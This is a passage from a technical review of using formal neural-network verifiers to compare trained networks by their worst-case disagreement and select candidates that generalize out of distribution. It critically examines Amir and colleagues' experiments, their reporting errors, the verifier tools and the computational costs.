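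An alternative is to keep all the survivors and average their outputs on each input. Amir and colleagues did this with three arithmetic networks and tested the average on 5,000 in-distribution and 5,000 OOD inputs. The correct answers range from −20 to 20 in-distribution and from −2,000 to 2,000 OOD.

| Network | Largest error, in-distribution | Average error, in-distribution | Largest error, OOD | Average error, OOD |
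|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.056 | 69.7 | 9.23 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.038 | 56.9 | 5.61 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.030 | 84.8 | 6.77 |
| Average of the three | 0.23 | 0.027 | 35.6 | 5.67 |

Averaging cut the largest OOD error to well below that of the best single network. Its average OOD error was slightly higher than network 8's, but someone without OOD data would not have known to pick network 8.

Amir and colleagues identify the surviving networks inconsistently, naming the averaged survivors as 5, 8 and 9 but elsewhere listing the survivors as 5, 8 and 10. By their numbering, network 9 comes from one of the five worst seeds and network 10 from one of the five best, so 9 is probably a mistake for 10.

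Part of this improvement is guaranteed. On any input, the error of the average is at most the average of the members' errors, so the ensemble's average OOD error could not have exceeded 7.2, the mean for the three members. The rest comes from errors in opposite directions, which cancel. Selecting for agreement limits this cancellation. If three survivors have PDTs of at most $\alpha$ under the absolute difference, their average is always within $2\alpha/3$ of each one, so it cannot correct an error much larger than $\alpha$.

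Averaging is riskier for policies. If one policy pushes left with force 5 and another pushes right with force 5, their average is zero force, even if either push would have worked. The c-distance skips such inputs, so policies with a low score on Cartpole or Mountain Car may still push in opposite directions.

In an earlier paper, *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) used verification with the opposite aim, to build groups of image classifiers that would not make mistakes together. A group vote helps only when some members are right. They started from images that every network classified correctly and defined a small box of altered images around each one. For each pair of networks, the verifier searched the box for an altered image that both would misclassify. The query used the same kind of joined network and required that neither half give its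 highest score to the correct label. A pair's mutual error score is the share of boxes that contain such an image. A network's uniqueness score is 1 minus its average mutual error score with the other members.

One experiment used ten trained classifiers of handwritten digits. Five formed a group, and their uniqueness scores were computed from 200 images of the digit 0. Two members scored about 88%, and the other three scored 91% to 92%. Replacing either of the two with a more unique network from outside the group made the group resistant to small alterations on more of the 200 randomly chosen test images, which included other digits. Replacing the most unique members of another group with a less unique network had the opposite effect. Accuracy on unaltered images varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

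The two methods select opposite kinds of network because only one of them can check outputs against known answers. Near a correctly classified image, the right label is known, so the verifier can search for errors directly, and diversity among accurate networks is useful. In a new input domain, the right outputs are unknown, so the other method has to use disagreement between networks as a proxy for error.

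### Verifiers for comparing two networks

Amir and colleagues ran every query with the verifier Marabou, which turns a query into a set of constraints and searches for values that satisfy them all, splitting into cases according to which ReLUs are on. Marabou is sound and complete, so given enough time it correctly answers the query at each step of the binary search. Amir and colleagues note that sound and complete verifiers currently suit only networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU.

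Most of the leading alternatives combine bound propagation, which computes a range for each neuron layer by layer, with branch and bound, which splits the problem when those ranges are too loose for a proof. As Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, the verifier often splits the problem into two cases, one where a neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample.

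The second query in the worked example shows why splitting matters. Over the whole domain, $N_1$ ranges from −10 to 10 and $N_2$ from −10 to 18. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference of up to 28, which does not rule out 12. Splitting at 0 and at 2 fixes the state of every ReLU. The networks are then identical on the two left-hand parts, and on the right-hand part they differ by $x-2$, which is at most 8. The difference is below 12 on all three parts, so the answer is UNSAT.

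The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of plain ranges, which preserves some of the connection between the two halves of a joined network. It runs on graphics processors and won the 2026 contest reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Marabou was not among the 13 tools ranked. The contest also tightened its rules on rounding. A counterexample must now satisfy the original conditions exactly to refute another tool's proof, and one that misses the output conditions by up to 0.0001 cannot. Errors this small matter little in a binary search with a precision of 1.

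Amir and colleagues point out that their method works with any verifier, so an engineer could also use a fast one that only computes upper bounds. But an upper bound may be much looser for some pairs than for others, so a candidate could get a high DS because it is hard to analyse, even though it behaves like the rest.

### Tracking the difference directly

A third group of tools analyses the difference between two networks directly. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) uses $f(x)=2.1x$ and $f'(x)=2x$, for $x$ between −1 and 1, to show why subtracting the functions' separate ranges overestimates their difference. The functions never differ by more than 0.1, but subtracting their ranges gives an interval from −4.1 to 4.1, as though $f$ and $f'$ could receive different inputs. Writing the ranges as formulas in $x$ solves this example, but the relation between the two functions is lost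 again once each passes through a ReLU that may be on or off.

As a test, Paulsen and colleagues joined a network to an exact copy of itself and tried to prove that the outputs match. ReluVal, a single-network verifier, timed out after several hours, and another, DeepPoly, could not prove it. ReluDiff proved it in under a second. Across 842 properties, ReluDiff proved 745, while no other tool proved more than 413.

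ReluDiff pairs each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same position in the other, and carries bounds on their difference from layer to layer. For paired neurons with values $y_1$ and $y_2$ and outgoing weights $w_1$ and $w_2$,

$$w_1y_1-w_2y_2=w_1(y_1-y_2)+(w_1-w_2)\,y_2.$$

The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the second adds the effect of the weight change. With $f$ and $f'$, the inputs are equal, so the first term is zero and the second is $0.1x$. A ReLU never makes a difference larger or reverses its sign, so the bounds stay tight there too. *NeuroDiff* (2020) describes a successor with finer approximations, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* introduces VeryDiff, which represents the differences more precisely, as zonotopes. A zonotope records how several quantities depend on the same variables, so errors from a shared source can cancel.

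*Revisiting Differential Verification* compares VeryDiff with general verifiers on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digit recognition. The researchers pruned each network by removing some neurons or connections. Each verifier then had to prove that the outputs of the original and pruned networks stay within a set distance of each other, or find an input where they do not.

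| Verifier | Aircraft: proofs | Aircraft: counterexamples | Digits: proofs | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |

VeryDiff found the most proofs on both tasks, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digits, probably because it also runs fast gradient attacks. A binary search needs both, so an engineer might run an attack first and use a difference-tracking tool such as VeryDiff if the attack finds nothing. VeryDiff refines its bounds only by splitting the input range, so it isn't guaranteed to answer every query.

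These results may not carry over to a pool of candidates trained from different seeds. A pruned copy inherits most of its weights, so $w_1-w_2$ is usually small. Networks with different random starting weights have no such relation, and neurons in the same position may compute unrelated features. For example, $N_1(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the same function as a copy that lists its two hidden neurons in the opposite order. But for inputs from −1 to 1, pairing neurons by position and using plain ranges gives a possible difference of up to 4, while subtracting the output ranges gives 2. Reordering the neurons fixes this example, but independently trained networks may not have neurons that match so well. *Revisiting Differential Verification* warns that larger weight differences can reduce the speed-up, and *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural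 Networks* makes the same criticism of earlier difference tracking. It also describes a method that accepts different architectures because it encodes both networks as one optimization problem, but that method produced only 16 proofs in the aircraft comparison.

Some of the newest work is less suited to comparing a pool of candidates. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) and Fukuda and colleagues both study whether one network gives similar outputs for any two similar inputs, so the two runs they compare share every weight. Fukuda and colleagues make branching more efficient by splitting on the sign of the difference between paired neurons instead of on each neuron separately. Their tool is incomplete, but it solved more problems than versions that split individual neurons. For candidates from different seeds, applying a general verifier to the joined network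 is still the approach supported by direct evidence.

### Writing the comparison as a standard query

Until recently, the VNN-LIB file format assumed a single network, so engineers had to build the joined network themselves. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that this hides the two-network structure from the verifier and that the file it checks is no longer the file that someone will deploy. Their new version of the format allows several networks in one query. The last query of the worked example would contain these lines:

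```
(declare-network N1
  (declare-input X1 real [1])
  (declare-output Y1 real [1]))
(declare-network N2
  (declare-input X2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))
(assert (== X1[0] X2[0]))
(assert (and (>= X1[0] -10.0) (<= X1[0] 10.0)))
(assert (or (>= (- Y1[0] Y2[0]) 9.0)
            (>= (- Y2[0] Y1[0]) 9.0)))
```

The first assertion gives both networks the same input, the second sets the input domain, and the third requires a distance of at least 9. The word "real" lets the verifier calculate with exact numbers, although the deployed networks will use rounded ones.

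An engineer can also declare that one network is "isomorphic-to" another, meaning they have the same structure but possibly different weights. This fits candidates that differ only in their seeds, but not $N_1$ and $N_2$, since $N_2$ has an extra neuron. Roy and colleagues expect the declaration to make verification much faster by letting the verifier reuse bounds from one network when analysing the other. Their examples are retrained and compressed copies, though, so the gain for independently trained candidates may be smaller. Tools have begun to support the format. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest came in a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and that the tools could read most of them but used the old format when a benchmark contained a construct they did not recognize.

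## What the selection experiments found

Amir and colleagues ran the selection procedure on five pools of candidates: one each for Cartpole, Mountain Car and the arithmetic networks, and two for Aurora. They then compared the survivors with the results of testing every candidate on OOD inputs, and report that every survivor was good. Their 2023 paper covers the four pools of policies. The longer 2024 version in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* repeats those results and adds the arithmetic networks.

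### The five pools and their survivors

A Cartpole episode lasts at most 500 steps and ends early if the pole falls or the cart leaves the platform. In the OOD test, the platform ran from 2.4 to 10 or from −10 to −2.4, and the cart started almost at rest near 6.4 or −6.4. The policy observes the cart's position but not the edges of the platform. It learned to balance the pole around position 0, which is off the new platform, so a policy that had learned to return there would drive the cart over the edge. Amir and colleagues called a policy good if its average reward reached 250. Bad policies usually earned less than 100, so a slightly different threshold would probably have changed few labels.

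In Mountain Car, the agent receives a small penalty for each step and a large reward for reaching the flag. During training, the car started at rest on the left of the valley, with the flag at 0.45. In the OOD test, the flag was at 0.9 and the car started between 0.4 and 0.5, moving left at high speed. A policy counted as good if its average reward was above 90, as in training. Twelve of the 16 policies passed, and the other four failed to reach the flag within the 300 steps allowed.

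In training, Aurora's senders started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the OOD test, they started at 2 to 8 times its capacity, on a link that could store few packets. The threshold for a good policy was an average reward of 99, which the researchers do not explain. Seven of the 16 policies in the first pool, trained on 50-step episodes, were good, compared with eleven of 16 in the second pool, trained on 400-step episodes. Longer training episodes may themselves have improved generalization.

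The arithmetic pool had no threshold separating good networks from bad. Of the 50 trained networks, the five with the smallest maximum error on the OOD test counted as good and the five with the largest counted as bad.

| Pool | Good candidates | Kept by PERCENTILE | Kept by MAX | Kept by COMBINED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 of 16 | 6, 7, 9 | 7, 9 | 7, 9 |
| Mountain Car | 12 of 16 | 8, 10, 15 | 2, 4, 15 | 2, 4, 15 |
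| Aurora, 50-step episodes | 7 of 16 | 7, 9, 16 | 7, 16 | 7, 16 |
| Aurora, 400-step episodes | 11 of 16 | 20, 27, 28 | 20, 22, 27, 28 | 20, 27, 28 |
| Arithmetic | 5 of 10 | 5, 8, 10 | good networks only | good networks only |

PERCENTILE left exactly three candidates in every pool. This is consistent with the rounding problem described earlier, so the number probably reflects the rule rather than how many candidates agreed.

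Across the five pools, PERCENTILE removed all 34 bad candidates, but also 25 of the 40 good ones. This matters little to someone who needs a single policy, unless the discarded policies were better than the ones kept. On the arithmetic task, the procedure kept the best, fourth-best and fifth-best networks and removed the second- and third-best. In the first Aurora pool, it kept policy 16, which had the highest OOD reward. So the scores separated good candidates from bad ones, but didn't reliably rank the good ones.

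The main text of the 2024 paper lists five surviving policies for Mountain Car (2, 4, 8, 10 and 15), but the appendix shows that each removal rule left only three. The list of five combines survivors from different rules, so a single run of the procedure would not produce it. All five policies are good, so the claim that the bad policies were removed still holds. But the combined list hides that which good policies survived depended on the rule, since PERCENTILE and MAX agreed only on policy 15.

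The inconsistent numbering of the arithmetic survivors could matter more, because the selection would have failed on this pool if network 9 had survived. The reported errors also suggest that 9 is a mistake for 10. The network labelled 9 had a lower average OOD error than network 5, one of the five best, which would be surprising for the real network 9 because it ranked 49th of 50 by its largest error.

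### How often random removal would do as well

A procedure that removed candidates at random would sometimes leave only good ones. If a pool of $k$ candidates contains $g$ good ones and $s$ survive, the probability is

$$\binom{g}{s}\Big/\binom{k}{s}.$$

For Cartpole, with three survivors, this is 10/560, or 1.8%. The next table gives the same calculation for each pool under PERCENTILE.

| Pool | Chance that one random pick is good | Chance that three random survivors are all good |
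|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 31% | 10/560 = 1.8% |
| Aurora, 50-step episodes | 44% | 35/560 = 6.3% |
| Arithmetic | 50% | 10/120 = 8.3% |
| Aurora, 400-step episodes | 69% | 165/560 = 29% |
| Mountain Car | 75% | 220/560 = 39% |

The last two results are weak evidence on their own, because luck would produce them fairly often. But random removal would succeed in all five pools only about once in 93,000 attempts, or once in 7,700 without the arithmetic pool. The disagreement scores in these pools therefore almost certainly contained information about OOD performance.

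That calculation assumes that the researchers fixed the input bounds, the distance function and the threshold before seeing any OOD results. They don't say that they did, and some of the bounds came from simulations of the trained policies. The calculation also doesn't estimate how often the method would work on a new task. Five pools are too few to rule out a method that fails on many tasks. If each new pool had only a 55% chance of success, five successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

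The three removal rules all use the same table of PDTs, so if that table separates the good candidates clearly, all three are likely to succeed. Applying them to five experiments therefore doesn't give fifteen independent results.

The order in which the method removed candidates provides some further evidence. In the first Aurora pool, it first removed policies 1, 2, 6 and 13, which had the four lowest OOD rewards. Random removal would have a 1 in 1,820 chance of picking those four first. On the arithmetic task, it removed all five bad networks within three rounds. If PERCENTILE rounds down, three rounds shrink a pool of ten to eight, six and then five, so the bad networks were the first five removed. Random removal would have a 1 in 252 chance of doing that. Amir and colleagues singled out these facts after seeing the results, so the odds somewhat overstate the evidence.

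Random selection is also a weak baseline. Without this method, an engineer would probably deploy the policy with the highest in-distribution reward, and Amir and colleagues do not report how often that policy was good. They mention that Aurora's policy 16, the best one out of distribution, earned less in-distribution than policy 15. This shows that the two rankings can differ, but not how often choosing by reward would have failed. If choosing by reward had picked a good policy in four of the five pools, the verifier would have added much less than the comparison with chance suggests.

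### Distances among the rejected candidates

The survivors agree partly because the procedure selected them for agreement, so their agreement is weak evidence for the *Anna Karenina* hypothesis. Amir and colleagues therefore computed the average PDT among the removed candidates, both between pairs of good ones and between pairs of bad ones. The pair counts below are calculated from the number of candidates in each group.

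| Pool | Average PDT, removed good | Good pairs | Average PDT, removed bad | Bad pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 | 8.44 | 55 |
| Mountain Car | 1.39 | 21 or 36 | 2.08 | 6 |
| Aurora, 50-step episodes | 20.67 | 6 | 26.22 | 36 |
| Aurora, 400-step episodes | 9.32 | 28 | 25.3 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 180 | 1 | 299 | 10 |

Good candidates were closer to each other in every pool, by between 21% and 63%. The comparison leaves out the good candidates that agreed most, which makes this result harder to obtain. But only two good candidates were removed from each of the Cartpole and arithmetic pools, so each of those averages is the distance between a single pair. The Mountain Car count depends on whether the researchers treated three or five policies as survivors, and the Mountain Car gap of 0.69 is only slightly larger than 0.5, the precision of the binary search on that task.

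In the Aurora pool trained with short episodes, the good policies that the procedure removed differed from each other almost as much as the bad ones did. In the pool trained with long episodes, the distance between good policies was less than half as large, while the bad ones were about as far apart as in the short-episode pool. The long-episode results fit the hypothesis much better. Selection still worked in the short-episode pool, even though the good policies it rejected were not very alike.

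The table does not include the distance between good and bad candidates, which also affects the scores. Suppose that the $g$ good candidates are on average $a$ apart, the $b$ bad ones are $h$ apart, and a good and a bad one are $c$ apart. The good candidates then have the lower average DS when

$$(b-g)\,c<(b-1)\,h-(g-1)\,a.$$

This extends the earlier condition, which assumed that good candidates were identical. Substituting the Cartpole averages gives $6c<10(8.44)-4(4)$, so $c$ must be below 11.4. With a larger $c$, the eleven bad policies would have made the five good ones look like the outliers. When good policies are in the majority, as on Mountain Car, a larger $c$ helps them. Publishing the average $c$ for each pool would show how narrowly each selection succeeded.

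### Aurora under other input distributions

Agreement over $\Psi$ does not depend on how often each situation in $\Psi$ occurs. If agreement also indicates good performance, the surviving policies should do well under any distribution over $\Psi$. Amir and colleagues tested this on both Aurora pools.

In the main experiment, the researchers drew settings such as the link's capacity and delay uniformly from a range. They then repeated the out-of-distribution tests with two truncated normal distributions, which are bell curves cut off at the ends of the range. One peaked 30% of the way up the range and the other 80%. For an initial sending rate between 2 and 8 times the link's capacity, the peaks would be at 3.8 and 6.8 times capacity, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 before truncation.

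Amir and colleagues report that all the policies their procedure removed earned low rewards under these distributions too. Taken literally, this conflicts with their main results, because the procedure also removed policies that passed the threshold under uniform draws (four in the first pool and eight in the second under PERCENTILE). They probably mean that the policies that failed under uniform draws also failed under these distributions, and that none of them survived the procedure.

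The new tests reused the same policies, PDTs and survivors, and changed only how the researchers measured performance. This makes it less likely that the labels "good" and "bad" depended on one choice of distribution, but it doesn't add new selections. The new distributions also cover the same ranges of network settings as the old one. A harder test would concentrate on rare combinations, such as the highest sending rate with the longest delay, where an average over uniform draws could hide a failure.

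Amir and colleagues describe only one kind of OOD scenario for Cartpole. All 20,000 test episodes started within 0.05 of position 6.4 or −6.4, although the input domain covers positions from 2.4 to 10 on each side. A policy therefore counts as good if it copes with starting near those two points. The test is weaker evidence of how a policy handles a cart that starts close to an edge or already moving fast.

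### Mountain Car with fewer good policies

Three quarters of the Mountain Car policies were good, so Amir and colleagues checked whether the procedure would still work with fewer. They kept all four bad policies and reran the selection with every possible group of ten, eight, six, four or two good ones. Then they calculated the chance that a policy drawn at random from the survivors would be good.

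| Good and bad policies | Runs | Good pick before selection | After PERCENTILE | After MAX | After COMBINED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 4 | 1 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 and 4 | 66 | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 and 4 | 495 | 67% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 6 and 4 | 924 | 60% | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| 4 and 4 | 495 | 50% | 74% | 87% | 88% |
| 2 and 4 | 66 | 33% | 54% | 63% | 63% |

Selection raised the chance of picking a good policy in every row, but that chance fell as good policies became rarer. With two good policies and four bad ones, a pick from the survivors was still bad 37% to 46% of the time. An engineer would not know that the pool was this poor, because all six candidates would have passed the in-distribution filter.

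The average distances suggest why the last row is so difficult. It has two good policies and four bad ones, with an average distance of $a=1.39$ between good policies and $h=2.08$ between bad ones. The good policies therefore have the lower average score only if $c$, the average distance between a good policy and a bad one, is below about 2.4, which is not much larger than $h$.

The share of runs that left only good policies shows more clearly how often the full selection succeeded. The last column gives the probability that three policies chosen at random would all be good. This baseline is right for PERCENTILE but not for MAX, which can leave a different number of survivors each time.

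| Good and bad policies | Only good left, PERCENTILE | Only good left, MAX | Three random survivors all good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 65 of 66 (98%) | 66 of 66 (100%) | 33% |
| 8 and 4 | 423 of 495 (85%) | 486 of 495 (98%) | 25% |
| 6 and 4 | 549 of 924 (59%) | 844 of 924 (91%) | 17% |
| 4 and 4 | 123 of 495 (25%) | 375 of 495 (76%) | 7% |
| 2 and 4 | 0 of 66 (0%) | 31 of 66 (47%) | 0% |

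The bottom PERCENTILE entry corrects a mistake in the preprints of both papers, which list 66 runs with only good survivors and none with a bad one. Those numbers would make the chance of a good pick 100%, but the same row gives 54.04%. That equals 107/198, the result if each of the 66 runs had three survivors and 107 of the 198 survivors were good. A run that starts with two good policies and ends with three survivors must have kept a bad one, so the two columns in that row are swapped. The corresponding table for COMBINED has a smaller error in the row for eight good policies, where the two outcomes add up to 493 runs instead of 495.

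The corrected row also shows that PERCENTILE could not have done much better here. With three survivors and only two good policies, the chance of a good pick is at most 67%. The rule kept a good policy in 107 of 132 possible cases, or 81%, compared with 50% for random removal. The scores were informative, but the rule stopped too early to remove every bad policy.

With four good and four bad policies, PERCENTILE kept at least one bad policy in three quarters of the runs, even though three good survivors were possible in every run. Stopping too early therefore doesn't explain these results. The reported percentage implies 386 bad survivors in the 372 runs that kept a bad policy, so usually only one survived. This would happen if one of the bad policies resembled the good ones more than the other three did, but the paper does not say which policies survived. MAX did much better with the same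 mix of policies, although both rules started from the same distances.

The method removed every unsuccessful model in the five full pools but not in all of these reruns, although Amir and colleagues write that it did so in all their evaluations. The 2,047 reruns are the most informative evidence about when selection fails, because they include hundreds of failures. However, the runs are not independent, since all of them use the same four bad policies and draw their good ones from the same twelve. One unusual policy can therefore affect hundreds of runs, and another set of Mountain Car seeds could give noticeably different percentages.

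The researchers could have extended this check to Cartpole and Aurora without new verification, since they already had the necessary PDTs. Those pools contain more bad policies, so the reruns could have tested a wider range of mixtures. For example, they could have shown whether two good Cartpole policies would survive among eleven bad ones.

### Weaknesses of the experimental design

The networks are far smaller than those in most current systems. The largest policies have 80 ReLUs, and every network produces a single number. Cartpole policies receive four inputs and Mountain Car policies two. Aurora, with 30 inputs, is closer to a practical application, but its tests used a simulated link with one sender and one receiver. The experiments on these five pools did not test whether agreement is equally informative for policies that process images or choose among many actions.

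The five pools also cover only four tasks. The two Aurora pools share an architecture, an input domain and an OOD scenario, so a feature of Aurora that happens to favour the method would improve its results in both. Each pool contains only one network architecture, so these experiments can't show how harmless differences between architectures would affect the scores.

The researchers used some discretion in choosing the Aurora pools. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, they used seeds 1 to 16, but the first Aurora pool consists of scattered seeds between 4 and 945. They say they chose arbitrarily among the policies that reached the in-distribution threshold. There is no sign that they chose policies to suit the method, but other sets of 16 might have given different results. Repeating the selection on several sets drawn from the more than 100 trained policies would show how much the outcome varies.

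The choice of distance function is another source of flexibility. Amir and colleagues do not report results for Cartpole and Mountain Car with the absolute difference in place of the c-distance. The invented Cartpole policies showed earlier that the choice between these two measures can change which policy is the outlier. If only one measure works on a given task, an engineer without OOD data needs a way to tell which one.

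The arithmetic pool has a more serious problem, because the researchers used OOD results to leave out the 40 middling networks. Suppose a good network never misses the correct sum by more than $e_g$, and a bad one misses it by $e_b$ on some input. On that input, their outputs must differ by at least $e_b-e_g$. Keeping only the best and worst networks makes this gap large. It also keeps the good networks fairly close to each other, since two of them can never differ by more than $2e_g$.

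The result was not guaranteed, because the bad networks could still have agreed with each other. With five networks in each group, the distance between the groups adds equally to both average scores, so the good group has the lower average exactly when its members are closer to each other than the bad ones are. The experiment tested this condition under favourable circumstances. An ordinary pool would include many networks with errors between the two extremes, and the procedure would have to separate candidates that differ much less in quality.

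For this task, a verifier could also measure errors directly. The correct output is the sum of two inputs, so the verifier could check whether a network's output ever differs from that sum by more than a chosen amount anywhere in the domain. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, the aerospace company Collins Aerospace describes a method of this kind for networks that approximate functions of a few bounded inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and uses formal verification to check that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Applied to the arithmetic networks, such proofs would replace labels based on 100,000 random inputs with labels that hold for the whole domain. They would not test the *Anna Karenina* hypothesis, though, and they require a definition of the correct output, which the control tasks lack.

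All five pools come from the same research group. Amir and colleagues released the code and benchmarks for both the 2023 paper and the extended version, so others can rerun the selection. A rerun could settle the discrepancies in the survivor lists, but it would reuse the same networks and design choices. To test the method itself, another team would need to train new pools on other tasks and set the input bounds, distance function, removal rule and threshold before testing any candidate OOD. The team should also include the policy with the highest validation score as a baseline and report any pools in which selection fails.

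## What verification costs and what cheaper searches miss

Choosing a policy by disagreement takes computing time both to train the candidates and to compare them. Amir and colleagues trained each Cartpole policy for 500,000 steps, each Mountain Car policy for 50,000 and each Aurora policy for about 3.9 million. The more than 100 Aurora policies behind the first pool therefore took over 390 million steps. Any method of choosing among several seeds requires this training. Verification adds computing time that depends on the number of queries and how long each one takes.

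### The number of queries

Each pair of candidates needs its own binary search, so with $k$ candidates, a search limit $M$ and a precision $\varepsilon$, the total number of queries is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\Big\lceil \log_2\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil .$$

Suppose $M=64$ and $\varepsilon=1$, so each search takes six queries. The times in the table are based on a single processor and one search per pair.

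| | 16 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 120 | 4,950 |
| Queries, one search per pair | 720 | 29,700 |
| Queries, four searches per pair | 2,880 | 118,800 |
| Total time at one minute per query | 12 hours | 21 days |
| Total time at one hour per query | 30 days | 3.4 years |

Cartpole needs four searches per pair of policies because the researchers compared the two policies on each side of the platform under two conditions on the sign of the outputs.

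Adding candidates increases the number of queries far more than adding precision does. Going from 16 to 100 candidates multiplies the number of queries by about 41, while halving $\varepsilon$ adds only one query to each search. The pairs are independent, so an engineer with 120 processors could compare 16 candidates in the time the slowest pair takes. The queries within a pair have to run in order because each threshold depends on the previous answer.

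Amir and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on a single processor, with 2 GB of memory for the policies and 1 GB for the arithmetic networks. They report these loads:

| Task | Queries | Inputs | ReLUs in the joined network | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 48,000 | 4 | 96 | all within 12 hours |
| Mountain Car | 10,080 | 2 | 160 | all within 1 hour |
| Aurora | 24,000 | 30 | 96 | all but 12 within 12 hours |
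| Arithmetic | 2,295 | 10 | 60 | over 96% within 1 hour, longest just under 13.8 hours |

These counts are much higher than a binary search requires. The arithmetic pool has 45 pairs, so its count works out to 51 queries per pair, and halving an interval 51 times shrinks it by a factor of about two quadrillion. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how much computation a new selection would need. The researchers also give no average or total running times.

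The number of ReLUs does not explain which queries were slow. The joined Mountain Car networks have the most ReLUs, yet every query on them finished within an hour. Some arithmetic queries took far longer on networks less than half that size. The number of inputs probably matters more, because it limits how many combinations of ReLU states can occur. If a network had two inputs and all its ReLUs were in one layer, each ReLU would switch on or off along a straight line through the input space. Together, 160 such lines create at most 12,881 regions, and each region is one combination for the verifier to consider. With ten inputs, 60 ReLUs can create about 93 billion regions. Deeper networks bend these boundaries and can have more regions, but adding inputs still raises the possible number in a similar way. Aurora, with 30 inputs, was the only task on which queries ran out of time.

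After a timeout, the engineer knows only that the PDT lies between the highest threshold that returned SAT and the lowest that returned UNSAT. With 12 timeouts in 24,000 queries, this uncertainty could affect only a few pairs. If more queries timed out, the engineer could compute the disagreement scores twice, once with the lower ends of the intervals and once with the upper ends, and check whether the same candidates survive.

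### Why a single query can be slow

Amir and colleagues point out that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the pool, but that each query is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here a proposed solution is an input, and running the network on that input checks it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

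A benchmark in the 2026 verification contest, described by Ladner and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has up to 100 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", that must all be made true. The corresponding network has one input per variable and two outputs. When every input is 0 or 1, the first output can reach 1 only if every clause holds. The second output is positive whenever any input is neither 0 nor 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at or below zero. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

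NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real queries are much easier. Four tools in the contest solved all 100 of these puzzles. But a network's size doesn't reliably predict whether a query will take seconds or days. Marzari and colleagues note that splitting the input range until the bounds are tight enough can also take exponentially many steps.

The verifier repeats some of this work from one query to the next, because successive queries in a binary search differ only in the threshold $\alpha$. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of Marabou that reuses earlier results. When the verifier proves that a combination of ReLU states cannot lead to a solution, it records that combination as a conflict and skips it in later queries. A conflict remains valid if the later query's permitted inputs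 and outputs all lie within those of the earlier one.

In a search for the PDT, raising $\alpha$ makes the query stricter. Conflicts from a SAT query would always carry over, because every later query has a higher threshold, but conflicts from an UNSAT query would not, because every later query has a lower one. This limits the saving, since the solver has to rule out every case to return UNSAT and usually produces more conflicts than in a SAT query, where it stops at the first solution. Elsaleh and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 1.9 times on three other tasks, including finding how much an input can change before a network's answer changes.

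### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verification has become much faster since the selection experiments. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), Marabou runs on CPUs and can divide a query among several of them. Amir and colleagues used only one. Most entrants in the 2026 contest used a machine with 32 virtual CPUs, 128 GB of memory and a GPU. On this hardware, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Most time limits ranged from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes per query.

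The benchmarks most like small policies gave even better results:

- ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. When researchers first published these queries, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took around two seconds.
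- Cersyve checks safety conditions for control tasks with two to six inputs. Its queries cover the entire range of states, as a comparison between policies does. Three tools settled all 12.
- A new benchmark called isomorphic_acasxu_2026 uses the version of the query format that allows several networks. Its name suggests that it compares networks with the same structure, although Ladner and colleagues do not describe it. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries with about 100 seconds for each, and the next best tool settled 40.

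These results suggest that comparisons that took Marabou hours might now take seconds or minutes. The contest did not include the Cartpole, Mountain Car or Aurora comparisons, so an engineer would have to test this on a few pairs of policies before planning a large pool.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The number of parameters says little about whether a verifier can handle a network, as three benchmarks from the same contest show.

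| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Range of inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | −2 to 2 for each input | 32 of 32 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |

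A small change to an image leaves most ReLUs in the same state, so the network is almost linear over the range the verifier has to check. Similarly, none of the three ReLUs in the toy policy at the start switches between positions 1 and 1.1, so there is only one case to consider, while the range from −5 to 5 has three. The lattice networks have very many parameters, but many of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs.

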